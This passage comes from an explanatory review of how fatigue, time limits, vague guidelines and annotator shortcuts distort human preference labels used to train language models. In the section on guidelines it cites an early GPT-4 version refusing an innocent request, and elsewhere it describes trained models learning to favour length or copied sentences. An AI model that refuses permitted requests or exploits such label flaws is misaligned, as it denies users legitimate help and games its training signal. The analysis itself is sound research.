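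The study was less suited to detecting fatigue within a session. It measured time as a percentage of each worker's whole period on the task, so someone who tired every evening and recovered overnight could look equally accurate in the first month and the last. Workers could stop whenever they liked, and they had 2.5 hours for a set of descriptions that took about four minutes. Few annotators with quotas or short timers work under such conditions. Hata and colleagues cite US Air Force research in which airmen's cognitive performance kept declining during long mandatory shifts.

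People who did poorly may also have left before their work could affect the averages. Only 657 of the 2,674 people who described images completed 100 sets, and only 177 of the 3,913 who checked answers did.

An experiment in the same paper shows how strong this selection can be. The researchers randomly assigned 1,134 workers to different standards for accepting their work. Some needed 96% accuracy on hidden test questions and others only 70%, and some in each group could see their score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, so workers did not adjust their effort to the standard. But of the 267 workers who had the strict standard and could see their score, 200 quit once they fell below 96%.

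Annotators can also put in less effort without becoming less accurate. Some workers wrote descriptions that were true but so generic that they would fit almost any image. Hata and colleagues classed about 7% of the people who described images, and 2% of those who wrote questions, as doing the minimum. An annotator comparing two answers could similarly stop reading closely and still make choices that are easy to defend.

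### When a time limit helps

Some experiments have found that time limits improve judgments. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers in the US and India whether documents were relevant to a search topic, and compared their answers with expert judgments. They report the best results when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document.

*Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena's doctoral thesis, is based partly on that work and describes four experiments. In the first, workers had no time limit and took a median of 13 seconds. That is enough to read about 50 words at 240 words a minute, so most must have been scanning for the topic. The majority choice of several workers agreed with the experts' choice at a kappa of 0.50 in the US and 0.47 in India.

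A 30-second limit is more than twice the time the typical worker took, so it should not hurry many people. When the researchers hid the document after 15 or 30 seconds but let workers answer sooner, kappa stayed between 0.47 and 0.50. Kappa improved clearly when they showed each document for a fixed time and made workers wait until it disappeared before answering. With 30 seconds, it rose to 0.61 in the US and 0.50 in India. The minimum time may have helped as much as the maximum, because it stopped people from answering after a glance.

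In another of the experiments, very short time limits lowered kappa. US workers reached 0.52 when they saw a document for 15 seconds, but only 0.39 when they saw it for three seconds. Among workers in India, kappa fell from 0.43 to 0.35. The shortest limits always came last, so tiredness could have contributed, but each worker had only eight documents to judge.

One experiment tested whether a fixed budget is better spent on many quick labels or a few slow ones. Each document got 150 seconds of attention in total, split into anything from 25 judgments of six seconds to three judgments of 50 seconds. The best results came from five or six judgments of 25 to 30 seconds each. When judgments were shorter than that, having more of them did not make up for the lost time.

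*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019) had a similar result with 60 participants. A 15-second limit sped up their work without significantly affecting its quality, although a study of that size could miss a small loss. Participants found judging easiest when they had short summaries and a minute for each.

These results do not show that three minutes is enough to compare two long answers, because that task may take longer than judging relevance. Someone can often spot a document's topic from a few sentences, but an error in a chatbot's answer may be in the last paragraph, which an annotator with three minutes may never reach. Even in the relevance experiments, the crowdworkers did worst on two technical topics, ultraviolet damage to eyes and carbon monoxide poisoning. The thesis suggests that time limits suit general topics better.

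### Order effects

The effect of task order can be mistaken for fatigue or can hide it. If a vendor puts the hardest pairs at the end of a batch, even rested annotators will make more mistakes there. If the hardest pairs come first, accuracy may improve as the pairs get easier, even while annotators are getting tired.

Maddalena varied the position of each document and reports that workers did worse on the first two they judged, while they were still learning the task. The difference appears among the US workers, whose average kappa was 0.39 on the first two documents and 0.54 on the other six, but not among the workers in India, who averaged about 0.47 on both sets.

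The order of questions about a single item also affects the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues in which annotators called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when a question about offensive language came before it. Beck and colleagues published a further paper in 2024 on the order in which annotators see the items. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators disagree about offensive language, cites the 2024 paper for an influence that its own analysis did not account for. A study of fatigue has to randomise the order of items for each annotator to separate the effects of fatigue from those of order.

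### Distress that pushes labels in one direction

A tired annotator who clicks at random adds errors in both directions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that distressed raters under sustained strain may instead come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that move on to practical advice. If many raters shift the same way, their labels will favour comforting answers more than they would if the raters were calm.

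More labels would not remove a shift like this. Suppose a fraction f of the labels comes from distressed raters, whose chance of choosing the comforting answer is higher by δ. If the chance for calm raters is p, the overall chance becomes

p + f × δ

If calm raters find two answers equally good, but distressed raters supply 20% of the labels and pick the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often, that answer wins 53% of the time instead of 50%. Collecting a million labels would only give a more precise estimate of the 53%. Giving each pair to three independent raters wouldn't help either, since the majority would pick the comforting answer about 54.5% of the time.

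The shift remains even if the raters are independent of one another. Shared working conditions also make their labels more alike, so each new label adds less information. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

All these numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, and have not measured any shift in preference data. They acknowledge that most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. In their proposed pilot, they would look for signs of the predicted style in three versions of an open model. This would test their measurements but could not show that distressed raters caused the style, because a company might have trained its model to sound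 warm.

Some testimony suggests that an annotator's state affects their labels. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one worker said that on some days they were irritated by how sensitive everyone is and might mark a tweet as not hate speech. Another found labelling hate speech so exhausting that they had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes. These accounts make it plausible that mood changes labels and that upsetting material tires people. They do not show that a whole workforce's preferences shift in the same direction, which the hypothesis requires.

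### An experiment on preference pairs

None of the studies above measures how much fatigue or time pressure changes the labels on preference pairs, and some work assumes a figure. For example, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) simulates annotators whose performance drops by 2% or 4% when they are tired.

To measure the effect of time pressure, a laboratory could first have a panel decide which answer in each pair is better, checking the facts and working without a time limit. It would drop the pairs on which the panel stayed divided. Annotators would then label the remaining pairs under randomly assigned time limits, such as twice, once and half the median time people take when unhurried. Every annotator would work under every limit, so that differences between people would not be mistaken for effects of the time limit.

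To distinguish fatigue from a drift in annotators' standards, the laboratory would randomise the order of the pairs and the length of the sessions, and show each annotator some pairs again. If accuracy fell late in a long session and returned the next morning, fatigue would be the likely cause. If annotators labelled the repeated pairs differently weeks later, even at the start of a session, their standards had probably drifted. The laboratory should also record which kind of answer the mistakes favoured, because errors that favour longer or more confidently worded answers do not average out.

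Such an experiment need not cost much. Suppose careful annotators are right 75% of the time and hurried ones 72%. If errors are independent, about 3,400 labels under each of the two conditions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Even if every label took the 8.2 minutes assumed earlier for a careful one, wages at $15 an hour would come to less than $14,000. The panel would cost extra, and the laboratory would need more labels if each annotator's errors tended to cluster.

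Distress is harder to test ethically. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters in neutral conditions with raters under induced stress, and note that this would need ethical review because it could retraumatise people. A vendor whose staff already handle disturbing material could avoid adding stress by randomising the order of their existing work. Raters would compare answers to requests for emotional support and to neutral factual questions, half of them before their shift on the disturbing material and half after it. If the hypothesis is right, those who rate after the shift should choose comforting answers more often on the support requests but judge the factual answers much as the other group does.

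## What happens when the instructions are vague or change midway?

A rested annotator with plenty of time can still give a misleading label if the laboratory has not explained what makes one answer better than another. Guidelines may leave a criterion such as "helpful" undefined, set conflicting criteria without saying which comes first, or be too long to apply in the time allowed. The laboratory may also change the rules after annotators have labelled part of the data. All four problems are more likely if the laboratory does not run a pilot first.

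### Three honest readings of "helpful"

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to reheat last night's rice and gets two correct answers. The first is two sentences long: "Yes, if the rice went into the fridge within an hour of cooking. Heat it until it is steaming all the way through." The second is 300 words long. It gives the same advice, but also explains that some bacteria survive cooking, lists the people most at risk from food poisoning, and suggests throwing the rice away if there is any doubt.

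An annotator who thinks a helpful answer solves the user's problem with the least reading will choose the short answer. Another may think a helpful answer leaves the user well prepared, and choose the long one because it explains why the fridge matters. A third may consider only whether the user gets the right advice, and call it a tie. All three have read both answers carefully and applied a reasonable meaning of "helpful".

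When instructions are vague, the final label for a pair of answers depends on which annotators happen to receive it. If 60% of annotators favour the short answer and 40% the long one, a majority vote of three will pick the long answer about 35% of the time. With 25 annotators, this falls to about 15%. The extra votes make the label more predictable, but it still doesn't show that 40% of annotators prefer the long answer.

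### What Anthropic and OpenAI told their annotators

Anthropic's 2022 project is the best-known case of an undefined criterion, since the company left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" mostly to annotators' intuition. It did tell them that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, which leaves open what to do when neither answer qualifies. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer is an apology for not knowing and a suggestion to try Google, and the other is a detailed explanation with subtle mistakes. The researchers considered the apology better, but their reward model scored the explanation much higher. This may not be the annotators' fault, because the researchers wrote both answers by hand and the reward model had trained only on answers from language models. Still, an annotator who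 doesn't check facts could easily make the same choice.

Clear instructions can also prove unsuitable. For the harmlessness data, Anthropic asked annotators to pick the more harmful of two replies. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this made it difficult to train models that were both helpful and harmless, because the conversations kept moving in a harmful direction. They recommended that others have annotators choose the better reply instead.

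OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labellers one order of priorities for training and another for evaluation. It told the contractors who labelled the reward model's training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explain that using the second order in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

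Under the evaluation instructions' rule for conflicts, annotators should usually rank the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They should prefer the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. This rule is far more useful than an appeal to intuition, but it doesn't settle the rice example, because an annotator still has to decide whether leaving out a warning makes the short answer slightly or much less harmless, and whether food poisoning counts as a medical matter.

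OpenAI also revised its instructions midway. For a time, annotators marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped the question because annotators had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content. Some prompts therefore lack some annotations. Another OpenAI project, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), used three labelling interfaces, and each went through several versions.

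Such revisions probably improve later labels, but the earlier ones stay in the dataset unless someone removes or redoes them. Suppose a lab reverses the priority of helpfulness and harmlessness after annotators have labelled 60,000 of 100,000 pairs. If the two criteria favour different answers in 15% of pairs, about 9,000 of the early labels will contradict the final rule, even if every annotator followed the instructions. Agreement figures would not reveal this if the annotators for each pair worked at around the same time, because they would have used the same version of the rules.

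A year later, OpenAI (2023) wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that a finished model can behave in undesired ways when the instructions to labellers are underspecified. It can give advice on committing crimes, for example, or refuse innocent requests. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 declined to help. A later version warned against smoking and then suggested discount shops and duty-free.

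OpenAI responded by writing rubrics that GPT-4 used to classify answers during training, for instance as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, or disallowed content. The company reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. But it made several changes at once, and it did not estimate how much of the original problem came from vague instructions, so its diagnosis rests on the informed judgment of people who saw the data.

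### What kinds of answers divide annotators?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could choose a tie or rate one answer slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences for about 12,000 pairs from the score differences. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had a significant preference.

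By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They had significant preferences on both sides for 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers developed a list of ten sources of disagreement by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. The table shows how common each was. A pair can have several sources, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

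| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
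| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers are 356 and 53 words long, so annotators faced much the same choice as in the rice example.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and not from annotators' errors, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. They inferred the sources of disagreement by reading the answers, without asking the annotators for their reasons. If someone had clicked at random on the necklace pair, the researchers could still have recorded the big difference in length as the source. The row for mistakes covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, and not annotators' errors. The sorting also depended on judgment, and when three of the researchers classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was just under 0.6.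 The table is a good guide to the kinds of answers that divide annotators, but it doesn't show how many annotators would stand by their choice if asked again.

Developers usually combine conflicting labels into one, and a reward model trained on the result shows little sign of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores. Its scores for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 points when some significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

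### Measuring what annotators do when criteria conflict

If annotators weigh helpfulness and safety differently, asking about each separately should raise agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 67% of the time on which was safer, but only 62% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. If they chose each option equally often, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. Some of the disagreement about the overall preference probably arose because annotators had no shared priority between the two criteria. Most of it remained when they judged each criterion separately, so conflict between the criteria was not the main problem.

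Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how annotators resolve conflicts among many criteria. They use the term discretion, from the legal term for a judge's freedom when the rules do not settle a case. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which answer in each pair fitted each principle better, or whether there was no clear difference.

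The principles agree on a pair if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other. They conflict if they favour different answers. For example, if one answer is to take an aspirin and the other is to see a doctor, "be helpful" may favour the aspirin while "refer to experts" favours the doctor. The principles may also favour neither answer, which leaves the annotator with no guidance. Conflicts made up 15% to 20% of pairs in the two datasets that Buyl and colleagues studied.

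When all the principles that apply favour the same answer, the researchers call choosing the other one arbitrariness. It occurred in 28.9% of such pairs in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, which also has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Annotators choosing at random would do this 50% of the time.

When two principles conflict on a pair, the researchers count how often the annotators' choice matches each one. They use the Bradley-Terry formula to give every principle a weight, much as a reward model gives every answer a score. If annotators side with "reject cruelty" over "be helpful" 73% of the time, the weight for "reject cruelty" is one point higher. Annotators didn't favor any principle in every conflict, but in Anthropic's harmlessness data the highest weights went to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting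 cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech were near the bottom, as expected in data about avoiding harm.

The arbitrariness figures depend heavily on GPT-4o's judgments. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, because it was compared with its own judgments. The 28.9% for Anthropic's annotators is therefore their rate of disagreement with GPT-4o about principles that Anthropic never gave them. Some of that disagreement probably comes from careless labelling, but GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs, and annotators may have had good reasons that were not among the 21 principles.

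Another limitation of the weights is that they pool everyone's labels. If a principle wins 73% of its conflicts, every annotator might side with it 73% of the time, or 73% of annotators might always side with it and the rest never. Annotators in the first case are undecided or inconsistent, while those in the second have firm, opposing views that a clearer definition would not change.

Buyl and colleagues argue that annotators have too much unexamined power over what models learn. That seems right for data like Anthropic's, most of which came from a few annotators. The study is less useful for deciding which of the labels are wrong.

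### What people who run annotation projects report

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers in North America about their annotation projects. All ten had labelled data themselves, and nine had also managed projects. Half worked on legal texts. Their experience may therefore differ a lot from that of a contractor at a data vendor.

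Harvey and colleagues classify labelling problems by their source, because each source calls for a different remedy. Eight interviewees described errors, which occur when an annotator doesn't follow the instructions. Much of the research literature is about workers who cheat, but these interviewees more often blamed tiredness, or habits such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords. Retraining or feedback may help in such cases.

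Seven interviewees raised ambiguity, where the instructions do not contain enough information to determine the label. The manager then has to rewrite them, since retraining people on an unclear rule won't make it clearer. Only two interviewees described impossible items, where the missing information is in the item itself, but preference data has plenty of likely examples. One HelpSteer2 prompt just asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes what such a server does, and the other imitates its command line. Even with a better definition of "helpful", an annotator would not know which of these the user wanted. OpenAI's annotators marked about 8% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training data as ambiguous, and had instructions to skip any that were very unclear.

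Nine of the ten interviewees raised subjectivity, where the label depends on the annotator's own values or beliefs. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions for this as well as for ambiguity, though that remedy is more debatable for subjectivity. They also describe identity problems, where the wrong kind of annotator does the work, such as an AI system when the laboratory wants human preferences.

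Managers can make things worse by blaming annotators for an unclear task. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large groups of annotators, although widespread disagreement more likely means that the task is unclear. As an inexpensive precaution, they recommend letting annotators say that an item cannot be judged, which helps to distinguish impossible items from ambiguous instructions. Repeated items can help to distinguish vague criteria from carelessness.

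Only one interviewee mentioned how hard it is to write guidelines that are comprehensive but not too long, so there is little testimony here about instructions that annotators have no time to apply. OpenAI's published excerpt from the InstructGPT evaluation instructions has about 740 words, which take roughly three minutes to read at 240 words a minute. That is as long as some of Google's Bard raters had for an entire task. Annotators don't reread the guidelines for every pair, so they work from memory, and hurried ones will probably remember the general rule and forget its exceptions.

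### Is disagreement a fault at all?

Three of the interviewees believed some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but they still needed a single label for each. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) object to this practice in *Position*, a short paper on what they call human label variation. They distinguish this variation from annotation error, which comes from sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. Clearer guidelines and better training can reduce such errors. They think variation reflects real differences between people and that developers should not try to eliminate it. They want developers to publish each annotator's label and to recruit annotators as carefully as survey researchers recruit respondents. When a system must reach one decision, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue a binding majority ruling but also record dissenting opinions.

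The paper argues for what developers should value and offers no new data. It relies on the *Diverging Preferences* study for the claim that fewer than 25% of disagreements are pure annotation error. That study did not measure annotators' errors, as explained above, so the true share could be much higher. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that telling error from variation is difficult in practice. Assuming that most disagreement is considered opinion would be risky for data collected under tight time limits.

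*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that people want different answers. It reports a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw 20 everyday prompts and picked the answer they preferred from four. For most prompts, the researchers chose three answers that differed in the values they expressed. For example, one might express traditional values, another secular values, and the third a balance of the two. The fourth was a language model's default answer. One person struggling with a loss may want comfort that draws on their faith, while another would rather hear that healing takes time.

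The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each participant's scores, leaving out choices of the default answer. In all five countries the averages clustered around the balanced position, but many people fell clearly on either side. Some of this spread would have appeared even if everyone had clicked at random. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned the two main dimensions of values, roughly seven for each. The average of seven random scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, so many people clicking at random would also look mildly traditional or secular. The researchers had also chosen the answers to differ in values, so ordinary pairs of answers should divide people less.

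People may disagree less about ordinary pairs partly because language models rarely produce the answers some of them want. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, on average across 21 models. This rose to 60% when they asked a model for four answers with diverse values. An annotator who wants a religious answer but sees two secular ones has to choose on other grounds, such as tone or length. The annotators may then agree, but no one can tell from the label whether they wanted a secular answer.

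Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this second method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, and 44% of the annotations include a written explanation. The explanations are useful here because a person who can say why they preferred an answer has probably read it.

### When a tighter guideline helps

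More precise guidelines remove errors when a question has a right answer, or when annotators share the laboratory's aim but have misunderstood how to apply it. For example, an answer that says rice is safe to eat after a night on the kitchen counter is bad advice. If the guidelines tell annotators to check how the food was stored, those who missed the mistake will correct their labels and agree that they were wrong.

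By contrast, a rule to prefer the shorter of two correct answers would settle the original rice example without changing the minds of the 40% of annotators who liked the longer answer. They would report the preference of whoever wrote the rule instead of their own.

Agreement rises whether a new rule corrects a misunderstanding or overrides a preference. If annotators split 60 to 40 before the rule and 95 to 5 after it, the chance that two of them agree goes from 52% to about 90% in either case. A rule can also raise agreement by discarding information. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees labelled gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where interruptions made it unclear whether to count a repeated remark once or three times. To improve agreement, the team labelled longer passages and so counted such remarks once, which lost the repetition that she thought would affect how listeners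 responded.

A company can still have good reasons to impose its own view. It has to decide which requests its product should refuse, and it may want answers of a consistent length. If it leaves these decisions to annotators, those who label the most will make them. But labels collected under the company's rules show how well annotators apply its policy, and the company should not present them as evidence of what users prefer.

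A laboratory could use a pilot to measure how many label changes under a new rule go against the annotator's own preference. Annotators would first choose the answer they preferred, then read the rule and label the pair again. Those who changed their label would say whether they had missed something or still preferred their first choice. With 400 changed labels, the laboratory could estimate the share that went against the annotator's preference to within about five percentage points.

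## Which shortcuts do annotators take?

Clear guidelines help only if annotators follow them. To compare two long answers properly, an annotator has to read both, check their claims and weigh their strengths, but someone who has done none of this can still click on an answer. Survey researchers faced the same problem long before language models. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick borrowed the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisficing" to describe respondents who settle for an acceptable answer because finding the best one would take too much effort.

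In Krosnick's account, a careful respondent works out what a question means, searches their memory, forms a judgment and reports it. Someone who satisfices may rush these steps, or skip the search and the judgment and report whatever looks plausible. Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common when a task is difficult, and less common when the respondent is able and motivated. Difficulty raises the effort a careful answer takes, ability lowers it, and motivation determines how much effort a person is willing to make.

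His theory was about survey respondents, who usually lose nothing by answering badly, whereas annotators can lose their jobs. The reasoning should still apply to annotators. It predicts that they will take the most shortcuts on long, technical pairs when they don't know the subject and doubt that anyone will check their work. The table lists the main shortcuts, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

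| Shortcut | What the annotator does | Which labels go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking without reading | Picks at random, or always the same side | Any of them, whatever the answers contain |
| Judging by a surface cue | Picks the longer, more confident or tidier answer | Those where the worse answer has the cue |
| Checking only what is easy | Verifies one simple property and ignores the rest | Those where the worse answer passes the check |
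| Asking a chatbot | Submits the chatbot's choice or reasoning | Those where the chatbot is wrong |

Careful annotators can outvote the random label noise that comes from random clicking. Annotators who rely on cues, easy checks or chatbots produce structured label error, meaning wrong labels that follow a pattern and so do not average out.

### Clicking without reading

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes a contractor who has trained models for several firms and told the news site 404 Media that they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst answer. Deliberately wrong choices do more harm, because a random choice is right about half the time, while a label from someone who reliably picks the worse answer cancels out a correct label from someone else.

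Careless clicking seems to be rare in research studies. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) mixed in answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these below the answer shown beside them more than 97% of the time, compared with at most 50% for random clicking. If everyone who was paying attention passed the test, at most about 6% of the ratings came from people who weren't. But these annotators had perfect approval records and typically earned more than £13 an hour, so they may not resemble contractors on a tight deadline. The test also shows only that they read enough to notice an answer on the wrong subject.

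An annotator can also repeat one answer that is usually safe. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of OpenAI's labelling in which people rated texts from 1 to 10. If most scores were 7s and 8s, simple strategies such as giving everything a 7 could fool the system for filtering out bad annotators, because a 7 would rarely be far off. Repeating one answer does not work on comparisons shown in random order, because always choosing the left-hand option is no better than chance.

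### Judging by tone

A confident tone is one of the easiest cues to use. To test its effect, Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions in different styles. A hidden instruction told the model to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use simple or technical words. Some answers were written without such an instruction. Crowdworkers then marked each answer for seven kinds of error, and the researchers themselves checked a subset of 300 answers for each kind. The table shows how many answers each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

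| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if every answer that the crowdworkers marked really was wrong, they found only about 9% of the faulty authoritative answers, compared with 57% of the faulty cautious ones. The researchers' percentages are less exact than they look, because the 300 answers were split among five styles, leaving only about 60 for each, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The crowdworkers' figures use the most common mark from several people, so a lone annotator who spotted a mistake would have been outvoted. These limitations could not plausibly explain the gap between 2% and 25%.

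The crowdworkers probably did not have time to look up the facts, although they might have done so and still been fooled. Their instructions were to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and typically more than £13 an hour, so they would typically have spent less than three minutes reading both answers and checking each for seven kinds of error. When they did not look up a claim, the answer's tone was one of the few things they could use to judge it.

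The crowdworkers also seem to have based several judgments on one impression. When an answer belonged to a different prompt, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although the instructions asked them to judge facts without regard to the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form an early opinion of an answer and then find errors to match. If so, the seven judgments requested for each answer may largely reflect that one opinion.

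A separate group rated the answers for overall quality. Their ratings correlated with how assertive (0.68) and how complex (0.53) an answer seemed. Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlations do not show that annotators rewarded the tone itself.

### Judging by length

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested length against accuracy. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 questions that need no special knowledge, then edited the answers where necessary. Half the answers had about 100 words and half about 50. Some were correct, while others contained factual errors or bad English. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, and 20 people with master's degrees judged a sample of 200 pairs.

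The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every version starts at 1,000 points, gains points when it wins a comparison and drops points when it loses one. A version rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
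| Several major factual errors, short | 937 | 832 |

By these ratings, crowdworkers would prefer a long answer with several major errors to a short correct one 58% of the time, but the experts would do so only 31% of the time. Crowdworkers penalised a correct answer by 121 points for being short, and a long answer by only 66 points for having major errors.

Annotators could have spotted some of these errors without any research. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Anyone who preferred it to sensible advice probably hadn't read it. The software made crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but reading two 100-word answers takes 50 seconds at 240 words a minute.

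Crowdworkers rated the long version above the short one in all six cases where only the length differed. It seems likely that some of them read little and went by length. Random clicking could explain why their ratings are so close together, but not why they preferred the long versions. Always clicking the same side could not have caused that preference either, because each pair appeared in both orders.

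Always picking the longer answer does more damage than the overall error rate suggests. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and careful annotators choose correctly 80% of the time whichever answer is longer. If 20% of the labels come from people who click at random, 74% of all labels are correct. The same is true if 30% of the labels come from people who always pick the longer answer. But annotators choose the longer answer in 55% of pairs in the first dataset and 69% in the second. A developer who knew only that 26% of the labels were wrong could not tell these datasets apart, though the second would teach a reward model to favour length.

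### Checking for copied sentences

Some annotators check answers only for what they can verify quickly. The best-known suspected case comes from a 2019 project by Ziegler and colleagues, one of OpenAI's first attempts to train a language model on human choices. Contractors at Scale AI read a Reddit post or news article and picked the best of four summaries. After 60,000 such choices, the model had learned mostly to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news.

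The labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They also compared the model with a baseline that just repeated the opening sentences of the text, usually the first three, and preferred the baseline for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the labellers were following guidelines that told them to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers examined 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained only supported statements, compared with eight and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries.

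The researchers did not think this could explain why labellers so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. They suspected that some labellers were mainly checking whether the sentences appeared in the original, which is much faster than judging whether a summary captures the main points. Scale had adapted its usual quality checks to return labels very quickly, because OpenAI was retraining the model as labels came in. The researchers say this made quality control harder, and that they failed to notice the behaviour.

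Nobody observed the labellers at work, so the shortcut remains a suspicion. Preferring the opening of a news article is also reasonable, since journalists usually put the main facts first. The preference for opening sentences is harder to explain on Reddit, where people telling a story often take longer to get to the point.

The paper's agreement figures are inconsistent, so they are little help in identifying shortcuts. According to an appendix, labellers chose the same Reddit summary as each other 46% of the time, but the same one as the researchers only 38% of the time. We would expect this gap if labellers shared a shortcut that the researchers did not use. In the main text, however, 46% is the agreement between researchers and labellers.

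### Asking a chatbot

An annotator can also give the whole task to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how common this was. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper, and collected 46 summaries. They then trained a detector on ChatGPT's summaries and on summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed. It classed between 33% and 46% of the new summaries as machine-written, depending on the threshold used. It classed all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human, which suggests, though from a very small sample, that it rarely misclassifies human writing.

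A larger study on Prolific, another site for paid online tasks, similarly estimated that workers used a language model for about a third of 168 summaries (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). The researchers then randomly assigned 720 workers to different conditions. The estimated share was 27.6% with no restrictions, and 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a language model and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Workers' own accounts were unreliable. Of 31 people who had pasted in traces of ChatGPT's interface or finished implausibly fast, only 11 admitted to using it.

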